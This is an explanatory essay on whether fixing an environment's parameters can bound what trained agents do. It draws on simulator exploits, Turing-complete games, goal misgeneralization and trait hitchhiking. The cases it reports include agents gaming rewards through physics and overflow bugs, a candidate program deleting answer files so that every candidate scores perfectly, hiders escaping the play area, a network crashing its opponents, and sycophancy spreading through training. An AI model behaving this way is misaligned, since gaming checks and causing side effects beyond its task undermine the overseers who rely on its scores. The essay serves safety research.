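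At each step, a player earns a reward of 1 if its goal is true and 0 otherwise. Hide-and-seek needs only one statement per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. Longer goals can produce a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the best sphere to hold depends on which one the opponent has.

Stooke and colleagues estimated that a world of 9 by 9 tiles could have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. They counted over 10¹⁸ goals made of three alternatives with three statements each, and more than 10³⁷ two-player games made from those goals. (With 200 statements, the upper limit in their formula is about 5 × 10³⁶, but the difference hardly matters here.) All of these games use only the four relations, so a designer can be sure that no goal requires an agent to persuade someone or write a program, because the relations cannot express either task.

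The designer still cannot foresee how agents will pursue the goals. During training, a program proposed tasks and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Over five generations of agents, the tasks it kept shifted towards stronger opponents and more competitive games. This shift resulted from the agents' changing performance, not from any rule favouring competition.

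The final agent earned reward on 95% of the test tasks. The researchers found that the rest were impossible even for a human player. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. One rewarded the agent whenever a sphere was neither held nor touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. A fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and often managed to pin it against a wall with its body.

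In another test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor, but the world had no ramp leading there. Training never included worlds like this. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. It then used a gadget that freezes objects to hold the slab in place, and walked up it. The researchers weren't sure why it threw the objects. It may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or it may have learned to move things around when nothing else was working. Either way, it made a ramp, although its goal was only to reach the pyramid.

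Some of the unplanned behaviour involved other players. Stooke and colleagues had 13 versions of the agent, from different points in the last generation's training, play each other in 1,000 worlds per pairing. In one game, an agent could move either of two spheres, and its opponent wanted one of them. With more training, agents more often chose the sphere that avoided a conflict, even though this did not raise their average reward in that game. In a version of Chicken, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves as training went on, but tended to dominate versions from very early in training. Inspecting the 200 statements would not have revealed these tendencies, welcome or not.

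XLand's successor, XLand 2.0, allowed some of the dynamics to vary too. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes this version, in which AdA trained. XLand 2.0 adds "production rules", a small language for describing what happens when things interact. One example task is titled "Wrong Pair Disappears". The designers can hide some or all of the rules from the players, so an agent has to discover them by acting. Experimenting becomes part of the task even if the written goal is only to bring two objects together.

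Researchers still use this approach in 2026, sometimes in much simpler worlds. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in XLand-MiniGrid, a flat grid version of XLand. Each task combines a goal from a fixed list with rules that turn one kind of tile into another. The agent can't see the goal or the rules, but the simulator has both, so the researchers can compute the exact sequence of subgoals that solves any task. They use these sequences to train the agent.

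A designer can therefore know a great deal in advance if the world has simple rules and no opponents. There may be solutions the designer doesn't know about, but a grid with a few tile-changing rules allows far fewer of them than a physics engine does. This foresight depends on simple dynamics, and an environment with few parameters can still have complex ones. The more dramatic surprises in hide-and-seek and XLand date from 2019 and 2021, so they cannot establish how often today's agents would produce something similar. But the task an agent faces still depends on the other players' policies, regardless of when the agent was built.

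### What a simulator contains by accident

Unplanned tasks can appear without any opponent, because a simulator is a program and may not do exactly what its designers intended. The designers reason about tasks using the transition function they had in mind, but the agent learns from the one in the code. If the two differ, the agent may find rewarding actions that should not be possible.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from digital evolution, which makes random changes to a population of designs and breeds from those that score best. The organizers picked the most striking of 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such surprises happen but not how often.

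In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Each aircraft caught a cable attached to two drums, and the software controlled the pressure on the drums. The scoring favoured a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once.

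Feldt eventually traced the perfect scores to the way the simulator stored numbers. A number too large for the available memory could roll over to zero. Some controllers produced an enormous force, which the simulator recorded as no force, so they received a perfect score. In reality, that force would have been disastrous. Feldt had chosen the aircraft, the cable and the goal, so a review of the planned tasks would have found nothing wrong.

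Karl Sims found a different fault when he evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator first used Euler's method, which advances the simulation in small steps and treats speeds as constant during each one. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up when things moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the resulting errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

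A textbook spring shows how the error can create energy. If the spring vibrates at ω radians per second and each step lasts Δt seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a spring with ω = 1 gains about 1% more energy each second, while one with ω = 10 nearly triples its energy. (These numbers illustrate the method and do not come from Sims's program.) Someone testing the simulator with slow movements could easily miss the problem, but a search that rewards speed is likely to find it.

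Sims fixed the faults that his creatures exploited, and the creatures then evolved realistic ways of moving. Researchers usually deal with such exploits in the same way, by finding the cause of a strange result and repairing the program. This works well when mistakes do little harm, but it cannot provide a safety bound, because a bound has to hold before anyone has seen the strange result.

Baker and colleagues had similar trouble with hide-and-seek. Their agents became very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the physics, and some hiders escaped from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. The designers had penalized leaving, but this only made it less attractive, whereas a solid boundary would have changed what the agents could do.

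### Harmless goals and sealed worlds

A defender of restricted parameterizations can reasonably reply that these behaviors harmed no one. The seekers surfed on boxes to see the hiders, which had been their goal from the start. Sims's creatures were selected only for speed in simulated water. In each case the agents found new ways to reach a goal the designers had chosen, and the results stayed inside the computer.

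Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, notes that simulated worlds for evolving robots usually contain little beyond what the task needs, such as walls and a light switch. Harmful side effects are often "impossible by definition", because the robot cannot damage itself or anything else that matters. Lehman also describes simulation as a protective buffer between a policy and the real world, which lets researchers try a badly designed reward, watch it fail and correct it with little harm.

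The reply is right about harm. These surprises show that knowing the parameters does not let a designer foresee what agents will do, but the damage can still be limited. In a properly sealed simulation, that limit can cover every policy as well as every θ. The designer can know, without predicting box surfing, that the seekers can only push, grab and lock simulated objects, whatever they learn.

Still, a fixed and harmless goal protects people only if every method that scores well is also safe for them. In the food game, the hiders' goal was to protect food, and they did it by imprisoning their opponents. Feldt's controllers were meant to land aircraft gently, but if he had trusted the scores and installed one, its method would have harmed the pilot.

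Some surprises did have effects outside the simulated task. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues report, evolution was supposed to repair a faulty program by making its output match target answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave every candidate a perfect score. The goal was harmless, but the candidates were code that could change files on the computer, which allows a much wider range of actions than moving a box.

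The other case involved a very narrow range of actions. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that output only the position of its next move. It learned to play extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to expand their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so the network won. A limit on coordinates would have prevented this, and a memory limit on each program would at least have confined the damage. Reducing the number of board settings would not have helped, since the tournament already used a single board.

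## How a fixed world can contain arbitrary computation: from cellular automata to Minecraft

In hide-and-seek, a designer can describe everything an agent can do in a few words: push, grab and lock simulated objects. Minecraft can be described just as briefly, since players mostly collect and place blocks. Its rules are the same in every game, and a single number, the seed, determines each new world's landscape. Yet players have used the blocks to build machines that do arithmetic, run programs and hold short conversations. The short description is still accurate, but it gives the designer little idea of what might happen.

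### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long tape divided into cells. Each cell holds one symbol from a short list. A head sits over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

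A very small table is enough to add 1 to a binary number. The head starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

With a suitable table, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every Turing machine, given unlimited memory and time. Some Turing machines, called "universal", can do this too. A universal machine imitates another machine by reading a description of it from the tape. That description is part of the starting data, so the universal machine can run any program without changing its own table.

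Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will finish. No such procedure exists, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that someone has a procedure H that always gives the right answer, "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of any program p, D runs H to find out what p does with its own text as input. If the answer is "halts", D loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
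3. Give D its own text. If H answers "halts", D loops forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The same argument rules out many other predictions. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a program will ever light a certain lamp. If a program doesn't use the lamp and we add a final instruction to light it, the lamp lights exactly when the original program finishes. Anyone who could always predict the lamp could therefore solve the halting problem. The same holds for any other event a program can cause, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

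People can often prove that a particular program will halt, or that it won't, but no single method works for all programs. Running a program can confirm that it halts, but no amount of waiting proves that it never will. Establishing a safety bound is hard in the same way, because the designer has to show that something bad never happens.

### Eight bits and an endless row

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all update together according to a fixed rule. In one of the simplest kinds, the cells form a row, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule, and there are only 256 possible rules. This is Rule 110:

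| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110 in decimal. From a single 1 surrounded by 0s, the rule produces 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and the pattern grows to the left.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is Turing-complete. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row. He first converts the machine into a simpler system that has a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of strings to add to it. At each step, the system removes the first letter of its string and, if that letter was Y, adds the current string from the list to the end. Either way, it then moves to the next string in the list, returning to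 the top after the last one. With the list (YY, N) and the starting string Y, the results are YY, YN, NYY, YY and so on.

Cook then translates the letters and the list into patterns of 0s and 1s. Under Rule 110, certain small patterns travel along the row and change when they collide. He spaces them so that their collisions carry out each step of the string system. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the original Turing machine halts. So no general procedure can determine from a starting row whether that sequence will ever appear, even though the complete rules of this world fit into one byte.

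*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) fills in some details of Cook's proof and confirms that it meets a more recent definition of universality. The proof needs an infinite row, with one pattern repeating forever to the left of the central section and another to the right. Each pattern is finite but may have to be arbitrarily long.

Rule 110's eight bits therefore do not produce unlimited variety by themselves. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) explains that the starting cells hold both the program and its input. A defender of restricted parameterizations could object that the starting row is also a parameter, and a very long one. If the designer fixed both the row and the rule, only one history would be possible.

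The objection works for Rule 110 because nobody acts in that world after it starts. An agent in a game does act, and it may be able to write the program itself. In the maze of Dennis and colleagues, the agent cannot move walls. Once the maze is fixed, the agent can change only its position, among 169 tiles, and its direction, among four, so the world has at most 676 states. A Minecraft player, by contrast, can rearrange the world block by block. Even if the designer allowed only one seed, reducing the parameter space to a single point, the player could still build any of the machines described below.

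### From a torch to a processor

Minecraft's computers use redstone, a material that carries power somewhat like an electrical wire. Players lay redstone dust on the ground to connect a power source, such as a lever, to a device, such as a lamp or door. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* that a signal starts with a strength of up to 15 and loses 1 for each block of dust it crosses. They also describe a component called a repeater, which restores the signal to full strength but delays it and lets it through in only one direction.

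Computation starts with the redstone torch, which normally supplies power. Minecraft101's *Redstone Logic* explains that a torch attached to a block goes out when the block receives power and lights again when the power stops. The torch therefore inverts its input, which makes it a NOT gate. According to the Minecraft Wiki, each change takes one tick, or a tenth of a second.

Joining two wires makes an OR gate, since power on either wire reaches the output. If the joined wire leads into a block with a torch on it, the torch is lit only when both inputs are off. This is a NOR gate, and combinations of NOR gates can produce every other logic function:

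| Function | When the output is on | How to build it |
|---|---|---|
| NOT A | A is off | A NOR A |
| A OR B | At least one input is on | NOT (A NOR B) |
| A AND B | Both inputs are on | (NOT A) NOR (NOT B) |
| A XOR B | Exactly one input is on | (A NOR B) NOR (A AND B) |

MITRE's *Digital Logic in Minecraft* (2021), a course for beginners, sets the AND gate as an exercise because the game has no built-in one. To add two binary digits, an XOR gate gives the digit to write down and an AND gate gives the digit to carry. A chain of slightly larger circuits adds longer numbers.

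The University of Maryland's *The Importance of NAND*, a page from another Minecraft course, concludes that anyone who can build a NOR gate can build an entire computer. This is true if the gates can also form loops. Without loops, a circuit's output depends only on its present inputs, so it cannot store data.

Two NOR gates are enough for a memory cell if each one's output feeds into the other. Call the outputs Q and P. The first gate computes Q = R NOR P, and the second computes P = S NOR Q, where S and R are buttons for "set" and "reset". Pressing S turns P off. With R and P both off, Q turns on. When the player releases S, Q keeps P off, which keeps Q on, so the circuit still stores a 1. Pressing R resets it to 0. In *computing in minecraft*, an account of early redstone projects, the player volumeelement calls this circuit the simplest way to store a result.

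Rows of these cells make a memory for numbers. A processor also needs a circuit for arithmetic, a list of instructions and a counter that tracks the next one. Finally, it needs a way to jump to a different instruction depending on a result, so that a program can make choices and repeat steps. CMSC 389E's *Digital Logic & Computer Architecture in Minecraft* teaches students to build the parts in roughly this order.

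*Deep Thought*, an article on Minecraft's official website, points out that the game's developers did not intend redstone for building computers. When a player showed the first one in September 2010, it amazed even Notch, the game's creator. Like box surfing in hide-and-seek, redstone computing came from fixed rules that each looked harmless on their own.

### What people have built

The 2010 machine could do arithmetic and logic, but had no memory of its own and no screen. A later builder, sammyuri, made a working version of Minecraft inside Minecraft, as Windows Central's *Inside CraftGPT* recounts.

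In 2025 sammyuri built CraftGPT, a small language model made of redstone. TechSpot reports that it has 5,087,280 parameters (here, the numbers a neural network learns) and occupies a space of 1,020 by 260 by 1,656 blocks, or about 439 million blocks. PC Gamer reports that it has a vocabulary of 1,920 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sammyuri trained the model outside the game, using Python and simple English conversations, and then copied the parameters into the build.

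CraftGPT can take two hours to reply, according to Eneba's *YouTuber Spends Months Building a 400 Million Block ChatBot in Minecraft*, even on a special server that runs redstone much faster than the normal game. Its context window is only 64 tokens. In the project's description, *CraftGPT*, sammyuri warns that the model often wanders off topic or produces garbage.

Another player has built a Turing machine with two symbols and 32 states. In *Turing machine with a tape 60 million cells in length*, a thread on a forum for redstone builders, the player explains how to get such a long tape without building it. In a "superflat" world, the game generates level ground in every direction. A strip of this ground serves as the tape, where a raised block stands for one symbol and a lowered block for the other. The machine took about three minutes to find the remainder of a four-bit number divided by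 3, and about 45 minutes to check that the brackets in "(()())" match.

### Super Mario levels that no procedure can solve

Arbitrary computation is also possible in games much more restrictive than Minecraft, which invites players to build things. In Super Mario games, the player runs and jumps through a level that someone else designed, trying to reach the end. *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for generalized versions of several of these games, no general procedure can determine whether a given level has a solution.

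Their proof uses a counter machine, a simple computer that stores whole numbers. It can add 1 to a number, subtract 1, and jump to another instruction if a number is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that the halting problem has no general solution even for machines with two counters.

In most of the constructions by Demaine and colleagues, each counter is a group of Goombas, small enemies that walk back and forth. Three tunnels lead past the group. Going through the first adds a Goomba. The second removes one, and Mario can get through it only if there is one to remove. He can get through the third only if there are none. The researchers connect the tunnels so that Mario has to carry out the machine's instructions as he moves through the level. They place the exit at the halt instruction, so he can finish the level only if the machine halts. In the New Super Mario Bros. games, a tunnel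 sometimes adds or removes two Goombas instead of one, so the researchers also had to prove that the machine could tolerate this error.

The problem is RE-complete, meaning it is exactly as hard as the halting problem. A program that tries every possible sequence of button presses will eventually find a solution if there is one, but will run forever if there isn't.

Demaine and colleagues also built a universal machine with eight counters that fits on a single screen of New Super Mario Bros. Wii. The level's layout never has to change, because the eight starting numbers of Goombas encode the program to run. No procedure can determine, for every choice of these eight numbers, whether the player can win, even though POET's obstacle courses also took eight numbers and were easy to foresee.

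The proof requires some changes to the real games. It assumes that any number of enemies can be on the screen and occupy the same spot, and that the timer is either removed or enormously long. In the real Wii game, the timer runs out, and pipes stop producing Goombas when eight are on the screen. Demaine and colleagues left open whether the result holds for several older Mario games and for Super Mario Bros. Wonder.

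### Why a real game is only nearly Turing-complete

No real machine has unlimited memory, so strictly speaking none is Turing-complete. *Turing Tumble is Turing-Complete* (Pitt, 2021) studies a toy in which marbles roll down a board and flip plastic switches. The proof therefore assumes an infinitely long board and an endless supply of pieces.

Minecraft's world border limits how much memory a machine built in the game can have. Esolang's *Minecraft (Game)* classes the game as a bounded-storage machine, a computer with a fixed amount of memory, and mentions Turing-completeness only for versions that ignore the border. The flat-ground tape can be just under 60 million blocks long, which gives about 7.5 megabytes of memory. The tape would also be very slow. For an earlier version of the memory, the player who built the Turing machine estimated that reading or writing one distant bit could take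 around two years.

A finite machine has finitely many configurations, so we could in principle list them. A tape with 60 million cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, can have 2⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different contents, a number with about 18 million digits. Including the machine's 32 states and every position of the head adds only nine or ten more digits. If the machine runs for more steps than it has possible configurations, it must have repeated one, and it will loop forever. The halting problem for this machine can therefore be solved in principle by running it for that many steps and checking whether it has stopped, but nobody could ever do this in practice. By comparison, the number of mazes that Dennis and colleagues' generator can produce has only 48 digits.

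"Near Turing-complete" is thus accurate, and it describes a laptop equally well. "Near" means that predicting everything is not logically impossible, but it gives the designer no practical way to do so.

A much smaller memory would give the designer a real bound. If agents could change only 20 on/off switches, and nothing else about the world varied, the world would have 1,048,576 possible arrangements, and a computer could check them all in moments. Limiting how much of the world agents can rewrite is therefore more useful than shortening the list of starting settings.

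### What a designer can still guarantee

These results weaken the premise that the designer has made sure no task is harmful. In an idealized Minecraft with unlimited space, no general procedure could determine what every machine players might build would eventually do. The designer would have approved a seed and a set of rules without being able to review everything they permit.

The designer can still guarantee some facts by checking what the rules allow, without predicting what each program will compute. Every cell in Rule 110 will always hold a 0 or a 1, whatever program runs on it. Similarly, a redstone circuit can only affect things in the game, such as blocks, items and creatures. If the game's code contains no way for redstone to send an email, no circuit can send one, even if it is running a language model.

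A system's computing power therefore doesn't determine what it can affect. CraftGPT runs a neural network with five million parameters, but it can only change blocks in a game. A thermostat does almost no computing, but if it controls a real furnace, a fault in it could burn down a house. Turing-completeness describes what a system can compute and doesn't give it any new connections to the outside world.

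This guarantee is only as reliable as the software that runs the game. A bug could let events in the game affect the computer, as when the tic-tac-toe program in the 1997 tournament made its opponents run out of memory. Even without a bug, large redstone machines can strain real computers. When the builder of the Turing machine sped up the game, the server sent so many updates that the player's computer could not keep up. On a server with human players, a machine's output can also influence the people who read it.

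Even within the game, an agent won't necessarily try to build a computer just because it is possible. A person spent months on CraftGPT because a redstone chatbot was the goal. An agent rewarded for collecting wood gains nothing from a processor and is very unlikely to build one by accident. But simpler machines can serve ordinary goals. *EvoCraft* (2020), which proposes Minecraft for research on open-ended systems, lists automatic farms and elevators, along with processors, among the things redstone can make. An agent that needs food might well have a use for an automatic farm.

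A modern AI agent has even less reason to build a redstone computer, because it already runs on vastly faster hardware, unless someone sets building one as the task. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) mentions building a computer in Minecraft as an example of a task that a future task generator might produce.

### What AI agents have done in Minecraft

Voyager, a 2023 system, was an early example of a language model playing Minecraft. It received information about the game as text and acted by writing short programs, which it kept as reusable skills. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the systems that showed agents could carry out long chains of steps in the game.

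The study by Zhou and colleagues, published in April 2026, tested directly whether AI agents could build redstone circuits. The agents had to make a device that lit lamps in a given pattern, such as all at once or one after another. The tasks came in five kinds, each with five levels of difficulty, and an agent could press the button to test its device up to 50 times per task.

The researchers made the tasks harder mainly by changing the numbers in them, but difficulty did not rise smoothly. Simple wiring could light four lamps at the same moment, but eight required a branching layout. Going from 32 to 64 meant dealing with signals weakening over distance, which repeaters can fix, though they add delays. Although the number of lamps is a single parameter, raising it forced agents to discover new facts about the fixed rules.

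The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 26% of the time without help. This rose to 52.5% when the researchers gave hints about what to investigate, and to 64% when they also added a second agent that ran controlled experiments. Even with this help, no model solved any task at the highest level. In one failure, an agent placed repeaters backwards and cut off 24 of 32 lamps. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can build now. The results still show that agents could already build working circuits when asked, though people had built whole computers from the same parts long before.

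By October 2026, AI agents could complete the main game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new, randomly generated world and told them only to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. This takes thousands of dependent steps, from making tools to finding a hidden stronghold. The agents had no assigned roles and divided the work among themselves, communicating through the game's chat and a shared memory.

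The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times on the Easy setting. It was the first time AI agents had completed Minecraft from start to finish on their own. They reached the dragon's dimension in about 13 and a half hours and took about as long again to win the fight. They worked out their own plan for reaching the goal the researchers had chosen.

Agents do much worse when they have to play as people do. Xie and colleagues gave them only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, and kept the game running while they chose their actions. No agent fully completed any of the 29 tasks in the benchmark's standard set. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 30.3 out of 100 on eight stages of the main game, and 38.4 when the game paused while it chose its actions. Tools that described its surroundings in text and carried out simple actions raised its score to 51.2 in real time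 and 81.0 with pauses. With both the tools and the pauses, it completed five of the eight stages.

It has been possible to build a computer inside Minecraft since at least 2010. What AI agents achieve in the game has changed enormously since then, and it still varies greatly with how they are connected to the game. A world's theoretical computing power is therefore a weak guide to what a given agent will do in it.

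How an agent connects to the game also affects what it can reach outside the game. An agent that can only send keyboard and mouse input to the game window is limited to what a player could do. The four Gemini agents instead controlled their characters by writing 2,783 programs that used a JavaScript library. JavaScript is Turing-complete, so the agents could run arbitrary computations without redstone. Outside a web browser, a JavaScript program can also normally read files and open network connections. Faldor and colleagues ran the game in a sandbox, watched it on a live dashboard, and could pause or stop it at any time, though they never had to. Fixing the seed would have made the agents' world more predictable without changing what their programs could reach.

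## What agents learn in a narrow environment and carry out of it

A sandbox limits what an agent can affect while it trains, but not what it has learned by the time someone copies it out and gives it other work. To cover what it learns, the argument for a safety bound relies on its third premise, that agents learn only what the posed tasks teach. If this is true, a designer who knows every task also knows roughly what the finished agent will pursue and what it will be able to do. Researchers have tested versions of the premise in environments simple enough to describe in a paragraph.

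### A coin that was always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a seed, so the number of levels is practically unlimited, but they all start the character at the far left and put the coin at the far right, with obstacles in between.

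In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin that always sat next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

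Nothing in the training levels could have prevented this. Let R be the reward for touching the coin, and let R′ be an imaginary reward of the same size for reaching the right-hand end. In training, an attempt that earns one always earns the other, so for every policy π and every training level θ,

expected R(π, θ) = expected R′(π, θ).

Training changes the network only through the reward it earns, so it reinforces "get the coin" and "go right" equally. Which one the agent learns depends on the network and the learning method, and "go right" appears to be easier to learn.

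Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To distinguish this from an ordinary failure of skill, they test whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal or if it is following a policy with no particular goal. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first assumption, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked to where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.0674 for an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved.

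Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a player that cannot see the coin would still bump into it. CoinRun agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin had some influence on their behavior. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training. Its standard agent outperformed a baseline by 3.63%, and even this small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

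"Go right" was one of two wrong goals that the agent learned from the same levels and reward. The learning method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates.

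The same researchers found similar failures in other small games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

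In CoinRun, agents went after the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Agents in the maze needed more variation, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

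These results weaken the safety case for a short parameter list, for reasons that have little to do with how harmful the tasks are. Fixing the coin's position made the set of levels smaller and easier to describe, and it also removed the only evidence that could have distinguished the two goals. The agent never misbehaved on any level in the original parameter space, so a bound over that space would have held. But the bound would not have covered any level outside that space, and people train agents in simulation largely to use them elsewhere.

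Researchers still can't reliably predict which goal an agent will carry over. To look for patterns, Brown and Young trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence and compared over 100 of these training histories across more than 250 unfamiliar environments (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their results suggest that salient features play an important role in which goal carries over. For example, the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line followed colour rather than another feature.

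### What a three-card game taught language models

Kuhn poker is a very small card game played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. Either may then bet one more chip, and the other must match the bet or fold. There are six ways to deal the cards and five ways the betting can go, so a hand can unfold in only 30 ways, which a designer could read through in a few minutes.

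Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by having them play this game, tic-tac-toe and a simple negotiation game against themselves. Before each move the model wrote out its reasoning. The only reward came at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers then gave the models eight reasoning benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, although the training had included no benchmark problems. They also trained versions of the models to imitate 25,000 expert games played by a larger model. These are the average scores, in per cent:

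| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the gain. It raised the smallest Qwen model's average from 34.0 to 43.4, and its score on one set of competition problems from 42.4 to 61.2.

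Liu and colleagues ran several controls to find out why. Performance collapsed when the model played against random opponents, so rewards unrelated to good play were not enough. Training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the model learned to exploit it. The model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, while its reasoning improved less than under self-play, where the opponent kept improving too.

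A detail of the learning method mattered just as much. One player may have an advantage, such as moving first, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that game and role. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. With the adjustment, it rose from 40% to 47%. The games and rewards were the same in both cases, so even a complete description of the tasks would not have shown whether training would improve or damage the model's mathematics.

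The researchers also had another model, GPT-4.1, look for three habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. One habit, working through cases one by one, appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions late in training. A player holding the jack considers what happens after folding and after calling, much as a student solving an equation tries n = 0, n = 1 and so on. Another habit, calculating expected values, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, as one would expect when few of the problems call for it.

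It is less clear how much of this ability was new. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in answering questions, gained the most. The two models that already had such training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash on six games, the base model won 18.7% of the time and the version trained by self-play won 59.5%, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version won 57.6% without any of this game training. Self-play may therefore have drawn out abilities that the base model already had, much as ordinary further training does. Its advantage over imitation was also uneven, since the Llama model did better on two of the eight benchmarks after imitating experts.

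For the safety argument, drawing out an old ability is as much of a problem as creating a new one. Kuhn poker contains no algebra; the model learned its algebra from the enormous amount of text it was pretrained on. POET's controllers were small and started untrained, so it was much more plausible that they would learn only what the tasks taught. That depended on the controllers rather than the obstacle course, so putting a pretrained model into the same course would weaken the premise even if the course's parameters stayed the same.

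### How training changes traits that nobody rewards

An agent may also pick up dispositions, such as flattery or a readiness to cheat, that are neither its goal nor a skill the task requires. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how this happens. They treat the responses a model might give as a population, in which training makes some responses more common and others rarer. Each response has a score s for some trait. The weight ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average trait score was E[s] and becomes E[ωs]. Since ω averages 1, the change is

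E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the trait and whatever training reinforces. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. (The full version has a second term for traits whose score changes as the model does. It is zero for anything that can be read off the response itself.)

Suppose a model answers questions that come with a user's hint. Half of its answers are correct and half agree with the hint, but the two overlap:

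| | Agrees with the hint | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 20% |
| Wrong | 20% | 30% |

A training step then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share of answers that agree with the hint rises from 0.50 to 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.52, although the reward depended only on correctness.

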